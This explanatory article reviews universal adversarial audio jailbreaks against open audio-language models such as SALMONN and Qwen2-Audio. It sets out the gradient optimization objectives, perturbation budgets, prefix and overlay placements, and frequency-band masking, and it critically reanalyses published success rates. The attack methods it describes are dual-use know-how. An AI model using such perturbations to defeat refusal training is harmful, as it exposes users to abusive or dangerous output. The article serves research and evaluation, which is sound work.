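# Universal adversarial audio jailbreaks against open audio-language models

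## How open audio-language models hear, and what makes a jailbreak universal

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input, usually together with written text. A user can play it a recording and type a question about it, or talk to the model directly. Like text-only chatbots, most of these models have had some training to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks use ordinary language, such as a role-play script or a translation into a rarely spoken language. A universal audio jailbreak is a sound, or a change to a sound, that an attacker computes from the model's internals and then reuses unchanged with many harmful requests.

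The computation needs white-box access, which means having the model's weights and being able to compute gradients from them. Most experiments therefore use open models, whose developers publish the weights. Common choices are SALMONN, from Tsinghua University and ByteDance; the Qwen audio models, from Alibaba; and LLaMA-Omni, a model for spoken dialogue.

### From waveform to language model

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant on a scale from -1 to 1. These models usually use 16,000 samples a second, so half a minute of sound is 480,000 numbers.

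The next stages often come from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Whisper's front end takes a 25-millisecond window of the waveform every 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in each of 80 frequency channels. These channels are Mel bands, which divide low pitches more finely than high ones, roughly as hearing does. The logarithms of the energies form a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Thirty seconds of audio fills 3,000 columns of 80 values. Whisper also rescales the grid to run from about -1 to 1, the same range as the waveform. This can mislead anyone comparing attacks, because a change of 0.02 on one scale has no fixed relation to a change of 0.02 on the other.

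The audio encoder, a neural network, turns the grid into vectors. Two small convolution layers halve the number of time steps, so that each vector stands for 20 milliseconds. A stack of Transformer blocks then mixes information across the whole window. The language model cannot use the encoder's output directly, because it takes vectors that represent tokens, the pieces into which it breaks text. An adapter shortens the sequence and maps it into the language model's input space.

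The open models differ mostly in how they connect the audio encoder to the language model. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that uses a later Whisper encoder with 128 Mel bands and pools neighbouring outputs, which leaves one vector per 40 milliseconds, or about 750 for half a minute. These go to the language model, Qwen-7B. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that runs two encoders side by side, Whisper's for speech and BEATs for other sounds, and joins their outputs frame by frame. A small Transformer (a Q-Former) then condenses each third of a second into a single vector, so SALMONN's language model, Vicuna, receives half a minute of sound as just 88 vectors. An attacker who controls the waveform can therefore adjust 480,000 numbers to steer those 88 vectors, which partly explains why very small changes can be enough.

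Audio vectors and text tokens enter the language model as one sequence, and the model writes its answer token by token. Refusals come largely from the language model. In SALMONN this is Vicuna, which its developers fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Tang and colleagues kept Vicuna's weights frozen and trained only the adapter and a small add-on. The audio tasks they list, such as transcription, captioning and emotion recognition, include no training in refusal, so SALMONN's refusals seem to come from training on text. Qwen2-Audio had somewhat more training relevant to refusal, because its developers also trained it on human-labelled pairs of good and bad answers to inputs that include audio.

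### How gradients reach the sound

A gradient shows, for each number in a computation, how much the final result would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input.

For this to work, every stage between the waveform and the answer has to respond smoothly, so that a slight change in its input produces a slight change in its output. The chain rule of calculus then multiplies the sensitivities of the stages, from the language model back through the adapter, the encoder and the spectrogram, to give a gradient for every sample in the waveform. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) call such models continuous in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, and include SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni among them.

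Discrete models such as SpeechGPT replace each stretch of sound with a token, the number of the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A slight change in the sound usually leaves the token the same, so an attacker has no gradient to follow back to the audio. Two attacks get around this. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) searches first for a harmful sequence of audio tokens and then for a waveform that produces it. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AudioHijack, which replaces the discrete choice of token with a differentiable sampling step during optimization.

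### The objective

The optimizer in these attacks minimizes the loss on a target text, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model, given the audio, would write exactly that text. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 1 in 100 and about 0.1 when it is 9 in 10.

Attackers have used two kinds of target. The first is an affirmative prefix, such as "Sure, here is". A language model conditions each new token on the ones before it, so an answer that begins by agreeing tends to continue that way. The second is a small collection of harmful sentences that don't answer any particular request. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025), the SALMONN study discussed in the next section, used such a collection.

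With the target fixed, most of the universal attacks fit one formula:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_i,\delta),\,y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_t| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every sample } t$$

Here $\delta$ is the sound or change the attacker is constructing, $M$ the model, $x_i$ one of $K$ requests or recordings, $y_i$ its target text, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows to any one value of the signal, which in this formula is the waveform. With $K=1$ the formula describes an attack on a single request. Averaging the loss over many requests pushes $\delta$ towards something reusable, because a $\delta$ that works for only one of them does little to lower the average.

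To make a sound that works across written requests, Gupta and colleagues left the request empty while optimizing the sound in their main experiments. They reasoned that a sound computed without any request cannot come to depend on one. When they wanted a sound that would work in front of different recordings, they averaged over recordings.

### One step with small numbers

Optimization proceeds in small steps, each a move followed by a clip. In the notation of the SALMONN study, slightly simplified, the new value of a sample is

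$$x_{\text{new}} = \operatorname{clip}\big(x - \eta\, g,\; x_0-\epsilon,\; x_0+\epsilon\big)$$

where $x_0$ is the sample's value in the base recording (the ordinary sound from which the optimization starts), $x$ its value now, $g$ the gradient and $\eta$ the step size.

In an example with invented numbers, a sample has a value of 0.300 in the base recording, and earlier steps have raised it to 0.315. The waveform budget is 0.02, so the sample must stay between 0.280 and 0.320. The attacker averages the gradients from three requests, which at this sample are -4, -3 and +1, to get a mean of -2. With a step size of 0.005, the sample rises by 0.010 to 0.325, and the clip brings it back to 0.320. A neighbouring sample is still at its base value of -0.100 and has a mean gradient of +1, so it drops to -0.105, which is within its range and needs no clipping.

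The program adjusts every sample this way at once. It then runs the altered sound through the model again, since the gradients have changed, and repeats. The step slightly raised the loss for the request with the gradient of +1. A universal sound is a compromise among the requests used to make it, which is one reason to expect it to work less well than a sound made for a single request.

### Four things "universal" can mean

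The word covers several claims that need separate evidence, and titles rarely make clear which of them the authors have tested.

In the most basic kind of universality, the same unaltered sound gets harmful answers to many different requests. Evidence for this has to come from held-out requests, which are harmful requests that weren't used to compute the sound, because an optimizer can do well on the requests it was given by exploiting their particular wording.

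A jailbreak sound is universal across base recordings if it still works when the other audio in the input changes. To test this, an attacker computes a short sound with some recordings of speech or music behind it, then plays it with a different one. A sound that passes the test on requests can still fail this one if its effect depends on details of the recordings used to compute it.

A jailbreak can also be universal across types of harm. Suppose an attacker optimizes a sound using only insults aimed at some group of people as the target text, and the sound also gets the model to explain how to commit a crime. This would suggest that the sound disrupts refusal in general, or makes the model behave harmfully in general, rather than just making one kind of sentence more likely.

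The last kind of universality is across models, which most authors call transfer. It matters for attacks on commercial systems because outsiders cannot see their weights, so an attacker would have to compute the sound on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which jailbreak images transferred poorly between models while jailbreak texts did better, and they leave open whether audio behaves more like images or text. Chen and colleagues report some success against OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio with sounds from their AudioJailbreak attack.

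### Beside, before or over

Where the attacker puts the sound changes what the model receives, and so how hard universality is to get.

In the simplest setup, the optimized clip is the only audio, and the harmful request is supplied as text. The encoder processes only the clip, so it produces the same vectors every time, while the text tokens change with each request. The language model therefore receives a fixed block of input that no ordinary text could have produced. Universality across recordings does not apply here because there is no other recording.

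Attacking with a short sound played before other audio is harder because the encoder's Transformer blocks mix information across the window. The vectors for the opening sound and for the speech that follows therefore each depend partly on the other. The attacker doesn't have to worry about timing, though, since the sound comes first whatever the speaker says and however long it takes. Playing the sound after the speech has a similar advantage, and Chen and colleagues did this in AudioJailbreak for an attacker who does not know beforehand what the user will say.

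Overlaying $\delta$ on a spoken request means adding the two waveforms sample by sample, so the same $\delta$ lands on a different vowel or pause in each request. Because the spectrogram takes logarithms, $\delta$ changes a quiet Mel band a lot and a loud one hardly at all, so its effect at the encoder depends on the speech underneath. This should be the hardest placement for a universal sound, but the published experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their success rates to settle the question.

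The placement also changes what the budget limits. A waveform budget of 0.02 limits how far each sample may depart from the original when the change is laid over speech. A new sound put in front of the speech has no original, so the same budget limits how loud it may be.

### How large a change

Audio engineers measure digital level in decibels relative to full scale, where 0 dB is the largest value the format can hold. An amplitude $\epsilon$ corresponds to $20\log_{10}\epsilon$ dB. A budget can also be expressed in steps of 16-bit audio, the format of compact discs and many voice recordings, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into 32,768 steps.

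| Waveform budget | Level relative to full scale | Steps of 16-bit audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -20 dB | about 3,277 |
| 0.02 | -34 dB | about 655 |
| 0.01 | -40 dB | about 328 |
| 0.001 | -60 dB | about 33 |
| 0.0001 | -80 dB | about 3 |

At the bottom of the table the attacker may move each sample by three of the smallest units the file can record.

The budget alone does not determine whether anyone would hear the change. A change that reaches 0.02 lies about 23 dB below the peaks of a voice that reaches 0.3, and the voice will cover much of it. In a faint recording with peaks of 0.03, the gap is less than 4 dB. Between words, even in the loud recording, there may be no sound to cover the change. Frequency matters too, because a loud tone hides quieter sounds near its own pitch better than sounds far from it, and the ear is more sensitive in the middle of its range than at the edges. The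 budget also caps only the largest change to any one sample, so it allows both a click that reaches the limit once and a hiss that reaches it at every sample, even though the hiss carries far more energy.

Simple measures are a poor guide to whether listeners will notice a perturbation. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, cite earlier work in which signal-to-noise ratios matched listeners' judgments poorly. They nonetheless describe their own waveform budget of 0.02 as perceptually subtle, based largely on how the spectrograms look. Gupta and colleagues put the limit of hearing much lower, at 0.001 or below, for the recordings in the SALMONN study. These statements can both be true because audibility depends heavily on the base recording, but a claim that a perturbation is "imperceptible" is poorly supported without a listening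 test.

### Attack success rate and judge models

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of test requests that get a harmful answer. Papers tend to shorten it to ASR, which in this field also stands for automatic speech recognition.

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers mostly use a judge model, a separate model that labels each answer as harmful or not. Gupta and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, and also checked its labels by hand. Chen and colleagues used a classifier built on Llama 2 in a preliminary comparison of spoken and written jailbreaks. Two judges can label the same answer differently, particularly when a response starts by agreeing to help but then gives something vague or useless.

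Because a model can agree without helping, driving the loss on "Sure, here is" close to zero doesn't guarantee a successful jailbreak. The model may follow those words with a refusal or nonsense. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason universal jailbreaks are harder than the older universal attacks on speech recognizers, in which the attacker specified the entire output and could optimize for all of it.

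A success rate also needs a baseline. If the model already answers 20 percent of the test requests with no sound attached, a 30 percent success rate overstates the sound's effect. The cleanest remedy is to test only on requests that the model refuses without the sound. Testing random noise of the same length and level also helps separate the effect of the optimization from that of merely confusing the model. The number of requests limits how finely the rate can be measured, since with 20 requests in a category, each answer changes the rate by five percentage points.

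### Precedents in images, text and speech recognition

Universal perturbations began with image classifiers. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that adding one fixed pattern of noise to almost any photograph could make a classifier mislabel it. Two years later Neekhara and colleagues caused similar errors in speech recognizers by adding a single perturbation to many different recordings, and in 2020 Li and colleagues developed a perturbation that didn't have to be aligned with the speech.

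None of these systems had refusals to break. The turning point for language models came when Zou and colleagues (2023) found strings of text that made safety-trained chatbots comply with harmful requests when appended to them. One string could work for many requests. Finding these strings was laborious because text consists of discrete tokens, so the gradient can only help identify promising replacements, which then have to be tested. Qi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to models that accept images, where the gradient can be used to adjust the input directly, as it can with sound. They adjusted an image until the model became likely to write sentences from a small derogatory collection. The image then broke refusals on other requests, including requests involving types of harm that the collection did not contain. Gupta and colleagues used the same method and sentences for SALMONN.

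*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the closest precedent in audio, though it involved no harmful requests. The researchers looked for a short sound that would stop Whisper from transcribing whatever came after it. Whisper ends every transcript with a special end marker, so they optimized the sound to make that marker the most probable first token, averaged over a set of training recordings. The sound lasted 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples), and its amplitude was clipped to 0.02 after every gradient step. On recordings not used in the optimization, it left the transcript empty in more than 97 percent of cases for each of eight Whisper models. Without it, the transcripts averaged nearly 18 words. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long utterances, but it still shortened their transcripts, on average from about 75 words to 11 with the tiny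 model and from 43 to 25 with the medium one.

In that experiment, the sound often kept working on other collections of speech, and when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing. But Raina and colleagues computed a separate sound for each model, so their headline figures don't measure transfer between models. They judged audibility from a log-Mel plot, where the sound stayed below about 1.5 "dB" and typical speech ranged from 1 to more than 3.5. These values are on a spectrogram scale and can't be compared with the levels in the table above. They say the sound probably resembles static. It is likely to be quiet but audible when no other sound covers it.

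Several later attacks use the same methods for related purposes. AdvWave, by Kang and colleagues, jailbreaks audio-language models but computes a new sound for every request. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the muting attack to Qwen2-Audio, where 0.64 seconds was no longer enough but 3.2 seconds silenced almost every recording. The paper also trains sounds that make the model do a different task from the one in the written prompt. Ziv and colleagues used gradients from Qwen2-Audio's encoder alone to build a universal change to the audio that forces a chosen phrase, such as a command to unlock a door. They count only exact matches with the phrase as successes, so their average rates of 73 to 93 percent are not comparable with rates based on a judge's verdicts on harm. AudioHijack goes furthest in controlling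 the model. Chen and colleagues report average success rates of 79 to 96 percent across 13 models at triggering behaviour the attacker chooses, including unauthorized use of tools, whatever the user asks.

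## One clip against 140 refused requests: the SALMONN experiment of 2025

Gupta and colleagues published their SALMONN study in February 2025 and revised it that July for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They present its sounds as the first universal audio jailbreaks. The study consists of 178 runs on one model.

The researchers consider two kinds of attacker. One controls both the sound and the written request, like a chatbot user who attaches a clip to a question the model would otherwise decline. The other controls only the sound, like a caller to a bank's voice bot, where the bank supplies the written instructions. Most of the results concern the first kind, because the tests pair a sound with a harmful written request.

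### The recordings and the target sentences

Gupta and colleagues attacked SALMONN-7B, which uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. They took five base recordings from SALMONN's code repository. The shortest is a man's excited remark, which lasts one second. In a two-second recording, a boy asks which mountain is the highest in the world. Two others last ten seconds each. In one, a man asks listeners to guess where he is while guns fire in the background, and in the other, a man talks about duck calls amid quacking. The longest is the first 19 seconds of a song with piano, strings and a singer. Some runs started from silence or random noise instead.

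The target text was the collection of 66 derogatory sentences from the earlier work on images. Some of the sentences attack particular groups and others attack humanity as a whole. In slightly simplified notation, the objective is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{66} \log P(t_i \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the sound, $t_i$ is one of the sentences, and $P(t_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model would write that sentence after receiving the sound and no written request. The program works with eight randomly chosen sentences at a time, so two runs from the same recording can end with different sounds.

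### Why the written prompt stayed empty

A sound optimized in front of particular requests might exploit their wording. Leaving the prompt empty removes that possibility.

The idea comes from *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023), which compares it to prompt tuning. In prompt tuning, developers adapt a model to a task by optimizing some of its input while keeping its weights fixed, which can work about as well as retraining the model. Qi and colleagues treat the derogatory sentences as a few examples of a "jailbroken mode". The optimized input is supposed to put the model into that mode, whatever request comes next.

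This argument shows that the sound can't depend on a particular request, but not that its effect will survive once a request is present. At test time the model receives the sound followed by a request it would refuse without the sound, and the optimizer never encountered that combination. A sound could even become specialized to the empty prompt. The experiment therefore has to test whether the sound works on real requests, and all 140 test requests count as held-out for this purpose.

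### What counted as a harmful answer

The 140 requests fall into seven categories. Three cover hate against groups that the target sentences attack, hate against other groups, and hate against individuals or people in general. The other four are illegal activity, physical violence, sexual content, and a mixed group that includes misinformation, political extremism and requests for someone's private details. The researchers collected the requests from earlier test sets and from ChatGPT, and kept those that Vicuna refused.

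Mixtral, the judge model, read each request with its answer and labelled the answer "Toxic" or "Refused". Its instructions list offensive language, discrimination, dangerous guidance, misinformation, personal information and political opinion as grounds for the toxic label. An answer could therefore count as a success without helping with the request, for example if the model responded with insults to a question about how to commit a crime. Harmless nonsense would have counted as a refusal. Gupta and colleagues also scored the answers with Detoxify, a classifier that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and checked a random sample by hand.

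As a control, they played the sounds while the model answered 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions from ARC-Easy, a public test set. A sound that simply broke the model would ruin these answers too.

### Success by type of harm

The best sound drew harmful answers to 13 of the 20 requests for the targeted kind of hate, or 65 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 43 to 82 percent. Because this sound was the best of several, its rate on new requests would probably be lower.

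The averages give a better idea of a typical sound:

| Type of request | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Hate against groups in the target sentences | 36.2% |
| Other hate | 35.3% |
| Physical violence | 19.4% |
| Mixed other harms | 19.4% |
| Sexual content | 18.8% |
| Illegal activity | 14.4% |

These averages cover eight sounds: one from each of the five recordings, one from silence, one from random noise, and a one-second universal sound described below. The percentages are consistent with 20 requests per category, which would mean the eight sounds got 286 harmful answers out of 1,120, or about 26 percent.

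The attack spread almost completely within hate. The model was about as likely to write abuse about groups missing from the target sentences as about the groups in them, so the sounds did more than make those 66 sentences likely. The spread to other harms was much weaker, and part of it may come from the judge's broad definition, because a model that tends to be abusive in general would score some successes on requests about crime without helping with crime.

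The choice of optimization length may also have raised the success rates. The researchers tried several optimization lengths for each recording and kept the most effective one. If they chose it using the same requests they reported results on, the rates are somewhat too high. The effect is probably modest, because longer optimization usually raised success only a little. It raised the average toxicity of the answers much more. The model kept refusing some requests however long the optimization ran, but the answers it did give grew more vulgar.

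The model mostly kept its ability to reason. A straight line fitted to the results gives an accuracy of 94.8 percent for a sound that never jailbreaks the model, and accuracy falls by 0.18 percentage points for each percentage point of jailbreak success. With a sound that succeeds 50 percent of the time, the model should therefore answer about 17 out of 20 questions correctly, compared with 19 for a sound that never works. The line explains only 12 percent of the variation in accuracy, so accuracy also varied for reasons unrelated to how well a sound jailbroke the model.

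### How often the model answers without an attack

Choosing requests that Vicuna refuses is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee a baseline of zero. Vicuna received the requests as text, while the attack targeted SALMONN, which adds an adapter, a small set of trained weights and a sound. Vicuna's refusals also vary from one attempt to the next.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) measured that variation in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*. They gave several models 350 harmful questions as text, five times each, with no audio and no attack. Vicuna-7B answered harmfully in 40 percent of attempts, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 68 percent of the questions. So nearly half of its harmless replies were to questions it answered harmfully on another attempt. SALMONN-7B answered harmfully in 24 percent of attempts and gave at least one harmful answer to 33 percent of the questions.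 Yang and colleagues don't attribute SALMONN's lower rates to better safety, because many of its harmless replies were irrelevant.

If Gupta and colleagues tried each request on Vicuna only once, their 140 requests could include many that the model would sometimes answer. They describe the refusals as reliable, which suggests a stricter check. Yang and colleagues say Vicuna isn't a safety-aligned model, but Gupta and colleagues say it inherited some alignment from ChatGPT, whose conversations it learned from. Both descriptions fit a model that often refuses but can easily be made to answer.

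The runs that started from random noise give the most useful baseline. The model gave harmful answers to 8 percent of requests with the unoptimized noise and to over 30 percent after optimization. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, even with only 60 requests, and the mere presence of a strange sound can't explain it, since both sounds began as noise. This is probably the study's clearest evidence that the optimization works. A success rate of 15 percent, for example, is less than twice the rate for unoptimized noise.

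Sounds that started from silence stayed under 10 percent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the optimizer needs some initial structure, but there is a simpler explanation in how spectrograms are computed. The energy in a frequency channel depends on the square of the signal, and the slope of a square is zero at zero. When every sample is exactly zero, all the gradients that pass through the spectrogram are zero too, so the optimizer has no direction to move in. Whisper transcribed the clip as the same single word at every checkpoint, as one would expect if the clip barely changed. If this explanation is right, we learn little from the silence result about which sounds make good starting points. The result is instead a second estimate of the baseline, roughly in line with the 8 percent from noise.

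### Limiting the change

The researchers tried three ways of making the attack less noticeable. They capped the change to each sample with a waveform budget, kept the change out of a range of frequencies, or left the recording unchanged and put a short sound in front of it.

Attacks under a waveform budget got SALMONN to give harmful answers to an average of 17.7 percent of requests. According to Gupta and colleagues, this method also produced the most toxic outputs of the three. The best runs succeeded on up to about 55 percent of requests at budgets of 0.001 or below, which allow only tiny changes to a recording.

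These tests seem to have used only the 60 requests about hate, because every rate the paper gives for an individual sound is a multiple of 1/60. The eight sounds in the table above averaged about 36 percent success on hate requests. Capping the change to each sample therefore seems to have roughly halved the average success rate, although the two sets of sounds also differ in other ways.

The researchers tested waveform budgets of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Success rates didn't fall steadily as the budget shrank, and for some recordings they were highest under the strictest budget. The boy's question had a success rate of 33 percent with no limit and 57 percent with a budget of 0.001. For the song, the rate dropped from 40 percent to 27 percent between the same two settings.

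Every change that a budget of 0.0001 allows is also allowed at 0.1, so a perfect optimizer with the larger budget would do at least as well on the target-sentence loss. When the smaller budget produces more harmful answers, either the optimizer failed to find the best sound, a lower loss didn't lead to more harmful answers, or the difference is measurement noise.

With 60 requests and a true rate of 30 percent, sampling noise can easily shift the measured rate by 12 percentage points in either direction, which is enough to explain the song's drop from 40 to 27 percent. The increase for the boy's question, from 20 harmful answers to 34, is harder to explain this way, but it stands out partly because it is one of the largest differences among many comparisons. The random choice of target sentences also adds variation between runs that a confidence interval based on the number of requests doesn't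 include. Measuring that variation would require repeating each setting several times.

With only five recordings, silence and noise, one or two odd results can also hide a trend, and silence may not have responded to optimization at all. The recordings also differed in their initial loss on the target sentences, which was 3.36 for the boy's question and 4.19 for the song. Gupta and colleagues found that recordings with a lower initial loss tended to do better under strict limits, and they suggest that these recordings need less alteration.

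Qi and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested images on MiniGPT-4, another model built around Vicuna. On 1,225 prompts, the share of toxic outputs rose from 54 to 59 to 67 percent as they doubled the budget twice. On a separate set of only 40 requests, success rates for violent crime and hostility towards humanity both rose and then fell over the same three budgets. This suggests that a larger test might have found a clearer trend for audio too.

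Weak alignment could also help explain why the size of the budget made little difference, but it can't account for a success rate of 57 percent without a contribution from the optimization. If some requests get a harmful answer after almost any disturbance and others get a refusal whatever the sound, a larger budget would add little. The requests that resisted long optimization fit this account. But unoptimized noise should then also work on the fragile requests, and it succeeded on only 8 percent. Weak alignment may still make small changes more effective than they would be on a better-defended model.

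It is less mysterious that very small changes can work at all. For a small budget, the largest possible reduction in the loss is roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \epsilon \sum_{t} |g_t|$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at sample $t$. A two-second recording has 32,000 samples, and a tiny helpful change at each of them can add up to a large effect. The same formula predicts that a budget ten times smaller would give a tenth of the effect. If success really is as flat as it looks, the benefit of a larger budget must level off well below 0.1.

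### The frequency test and the 8,000 Hz ceiling

To hide the change from listeners, the researchers also tried removing it from the frequencies that people hear best. They used four ranges: 1,000 to 8,000 Hz, 100 to 10,000 Hz, 50 to 15,000 Hz and 40 to 20,000 Hz. In theory, the last three still let the attacker change some very high frequencies.

In practice, the recordings contained nothing above 8,000 Hz, because they had 16,000 samples a second and a digital recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate. All four settings removed the whole upper part of the signal, leaving only the frequencies below 1,000, 100, 50 or 40 Hz. The experiment therefore tested whether an attack can work through low frequencies, and its results don't show whether one can work through sounds too high for people to hear.

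The strictest setting, which kept only frequencies below 40 Hz, produced strange results. The boy's question still had a success rate of 37 percent, slightly above its rate with no limit. The song's rate was 12 percent, close to that of unoptimized noise. Whisper's 25-millisecond window is just long enough for one cycle of a 40 Hz tone, so the front end can barely tell the remaining frequencies apart.

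The printed formula also doesn't match the accompanying text. The text describes hiding the change made to the recording, but the formula filters the whole altered recording. If applied literally at the strictest setting, it would remove nearly all of the boy's voice along with the attack, leaving a low rumble. The 37 percent success rate would then apply to that rumble, rather than to intact speech with a hidden change.

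### A one-second sound in front of other recordings

In the prefix tests, the added sound lasted between 0.01 and 2 seconds and could use the full range of the waveform, so only its brevity made it less noticeable. One 0.01-second prefix (160 samples), placed before the song, got 10 harmful answers out of 60, or 17 percent. The 95 percent interval is about 9 to 28 percent, so its lower end is close to the baseline for noise.

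Each sound so far was made for a particular base recording. To make one that would work in front of others, Gupta and colleagues optimized a one-second prefix on four of their five recordings, averaging the loss over the four, and then tested it in front of the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different recording each time. The prefix had a maximum amplitude of 0.1 on the waveform, and they say it can be heard as a short burst of noise.

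| Recording after the prefix | Length | Harmful answers out of 60 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited remark | 1 s | 12 | 20.0% |
| Boy's question | 2 s | 14 | 23.3% |
| Question with gunfire | 10 s | 22 | 36.7% |
| Duck calls | 10 s | 22 | 36.7% |
| Song | 19 s | 15 | 25.0% |
| None | – | 24 | 40.0% |

The average over the five held-out recordings is 28.3 percent, more than three times the rate for unoptimized noise. Even the lowest rate, 20 percent, is well above that baseline. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence of universality across recordings, though only for requests about hate, which are closest to the target sentences. A stricter test would also have put one second of ordinary noise before each recording to show how much the optimization contributed in this setting.

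The prefix did better when played alone, with 24 harmful answers out of 60, or 40 percent. The 95 percent interval for that rate is about 29 to 53 percent. Its lower end is just above the 28.3 percent average, so adding another recording could lower the rate by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

Some drop in success would make sense, because the encoder mixes information from the prefix with information from whatever follows. But longer recordings didn't seem to dilute the attack, even though they reduce the prefix's share of the vectors that reach the language model. At three vectors per second of sound, the prefix accounts for about three vectors and the song for about 57. The shortest recording had the lowest success rate, and the two ten-second recordings had the highest. Gupta and colleagues also found no clear link between a recording's length or content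 and how well attacks carried over to it, though with five recordings they could have detected only a strong link.

They made another version of the prefix using all five recordings, and it reached a lower loss than the sounds they had optimized from individual recordings. This is surprising because a sound that has to work in several settings should fit each of them less well. They think this suggests that training on several recordings captures toxicity better. The starting point could also explain the lower loss, because their prefixes began as random noise, while the individual sounds began as speech or music that the optimizer had to work around.

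The universal prefix also made the model give toxic replies to harmless prompts, including an empty prompt and some in languages other than English. An attacker who controls only the audio could therefore expose an ordinary user to abuse, even if the user asked for nothing objectionable.

The abusive replies to harmless prompts also help to explain what the sound does. A harmless prompt gives the model nothing to refuse, so these replies can't come from a failure to refuse. The sound itself must be making abusive text more likely. The good results on the reasoning questions are consistent with this, since a multiple-choice answer leaves little room for abuse.

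## Which frequencies and moments carry the attack: experiments of 2026

The SALMONN experiments showed that a small change to a recording can be enough to jailbreak a model, but they did not show which parts of the change are responsible. A perturbation can cover every frequency and moment of a recording, and perhaps only some of them matter. Several groups tested this in 2026, mostly on newer models.

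Wang, Na and colleagues (2026) studied which frequencies matter to the attack in *GRM*, released in April and due to appear at the ACM Multimedia conference in November. Their method, gradient-ratio masking (GRM), builds a universal perturbation that changes only selected Mel bands. They assume an attacker who adds the same perturbation to all of a model's audio input. Users would soon notice if it also garbled ordinary requests, so the researchers looked for bands that matter a lot to the jailbreak and little to the understanding of speech.

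### Scoring the bands

All four target models use the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, so their spectrograms have 128 Mel bands. Wang and colleagues computed two gradients for each band. The jailbreak gradient measures how strongly the loss on an affirmative prefix responds to changes in the band. The transcription gradient measures how strongly Whisper's loss on the correct transcript responds to the same changes. The score of band $k$ is the ratio

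$$\text{score}(k)=\frac{\sum_t \left|\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}/\partial S_{k,t}\right|}{\sum_t \left|\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcript}}/\partial S_{k,t}\right| + c}$$

where $S_{k,t}$ is the spectrogram's value in band $k$ at time $t$, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sums cover only the part of the recording that contains speech.

An example with invented numbers shows how the ranking works:

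| Band | Jailbreak gradient | Transcription gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

An attacker who can use two bands would choose B and C, which have the highest scores. Band A has the largest jailbreak gradient, but changing it would also damage the transcript most. Band C has little effect on either the jailbreak or the transcript, yet it scores higher than A, which shows a weakness of using a ratio. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem, but don't eliminate it, by setting a minimum value for the denominator.

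They scored the bands for each training recording, kept the highest-scoring ones, and added up each band's kept scores across the training set. The bands with the highest totals form the mask, which for Qwen2-Audio contains 48 of the 128 bands.

### One perturbation for every recording

The optimization then works on the spectrogram directly. In slightly simplified notation, the objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}(S') + \lambda\,\big\lVert e(S')-e(S)\big\rVert^2, \qquad S' = S + M\odot\operatorname{clip}(\delta,-0.5,\,0.5)$$

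Here $S$ is the spectrogram of a spoken request and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The mask $M$ is 1 in the selected bands and 0 elsewhere, so the perturbation changes only the selected bands. The spectrogram budget is 0.5, a value the researchers took from the defence ALMGuard.

The second term is meant to preserve the request's meaning. The function $e$ gives a summary vector from the last layer of the audio encoder, and the term grows as the perturbed recording's vector moves away from the original's. The weight $\lambda$ sets the term's importance relative to the jailbreak. Without it, the optimizer could lower the prefix loss by making the request unrecognizable, and the model would then agree to help with something else.

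GRM's perturbation covers the full 30 seconds that the encoder takes in, or 3,000 columns of the spectrogram. A five-second request fills only 500 of those columns, and the other 2,500 contain the perturbation over silence. So although GRM overlays its perturbation on speech, most of it may act like a separate sound played after a short request. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the parts over speech and over silence each contribute.

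### Results on four models

The researchers had a speech synthesizer read the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set. They trained on 80 percent of the recordings and tested on the remaining 104. The target models were Qwen2-Audio; its successor, Qwen2.5-Omni; LLaMA-Omni2, a spoken chatbot; and MERaLiON-2, a model developed for Singapore. The judge model was Llama Guard 3.

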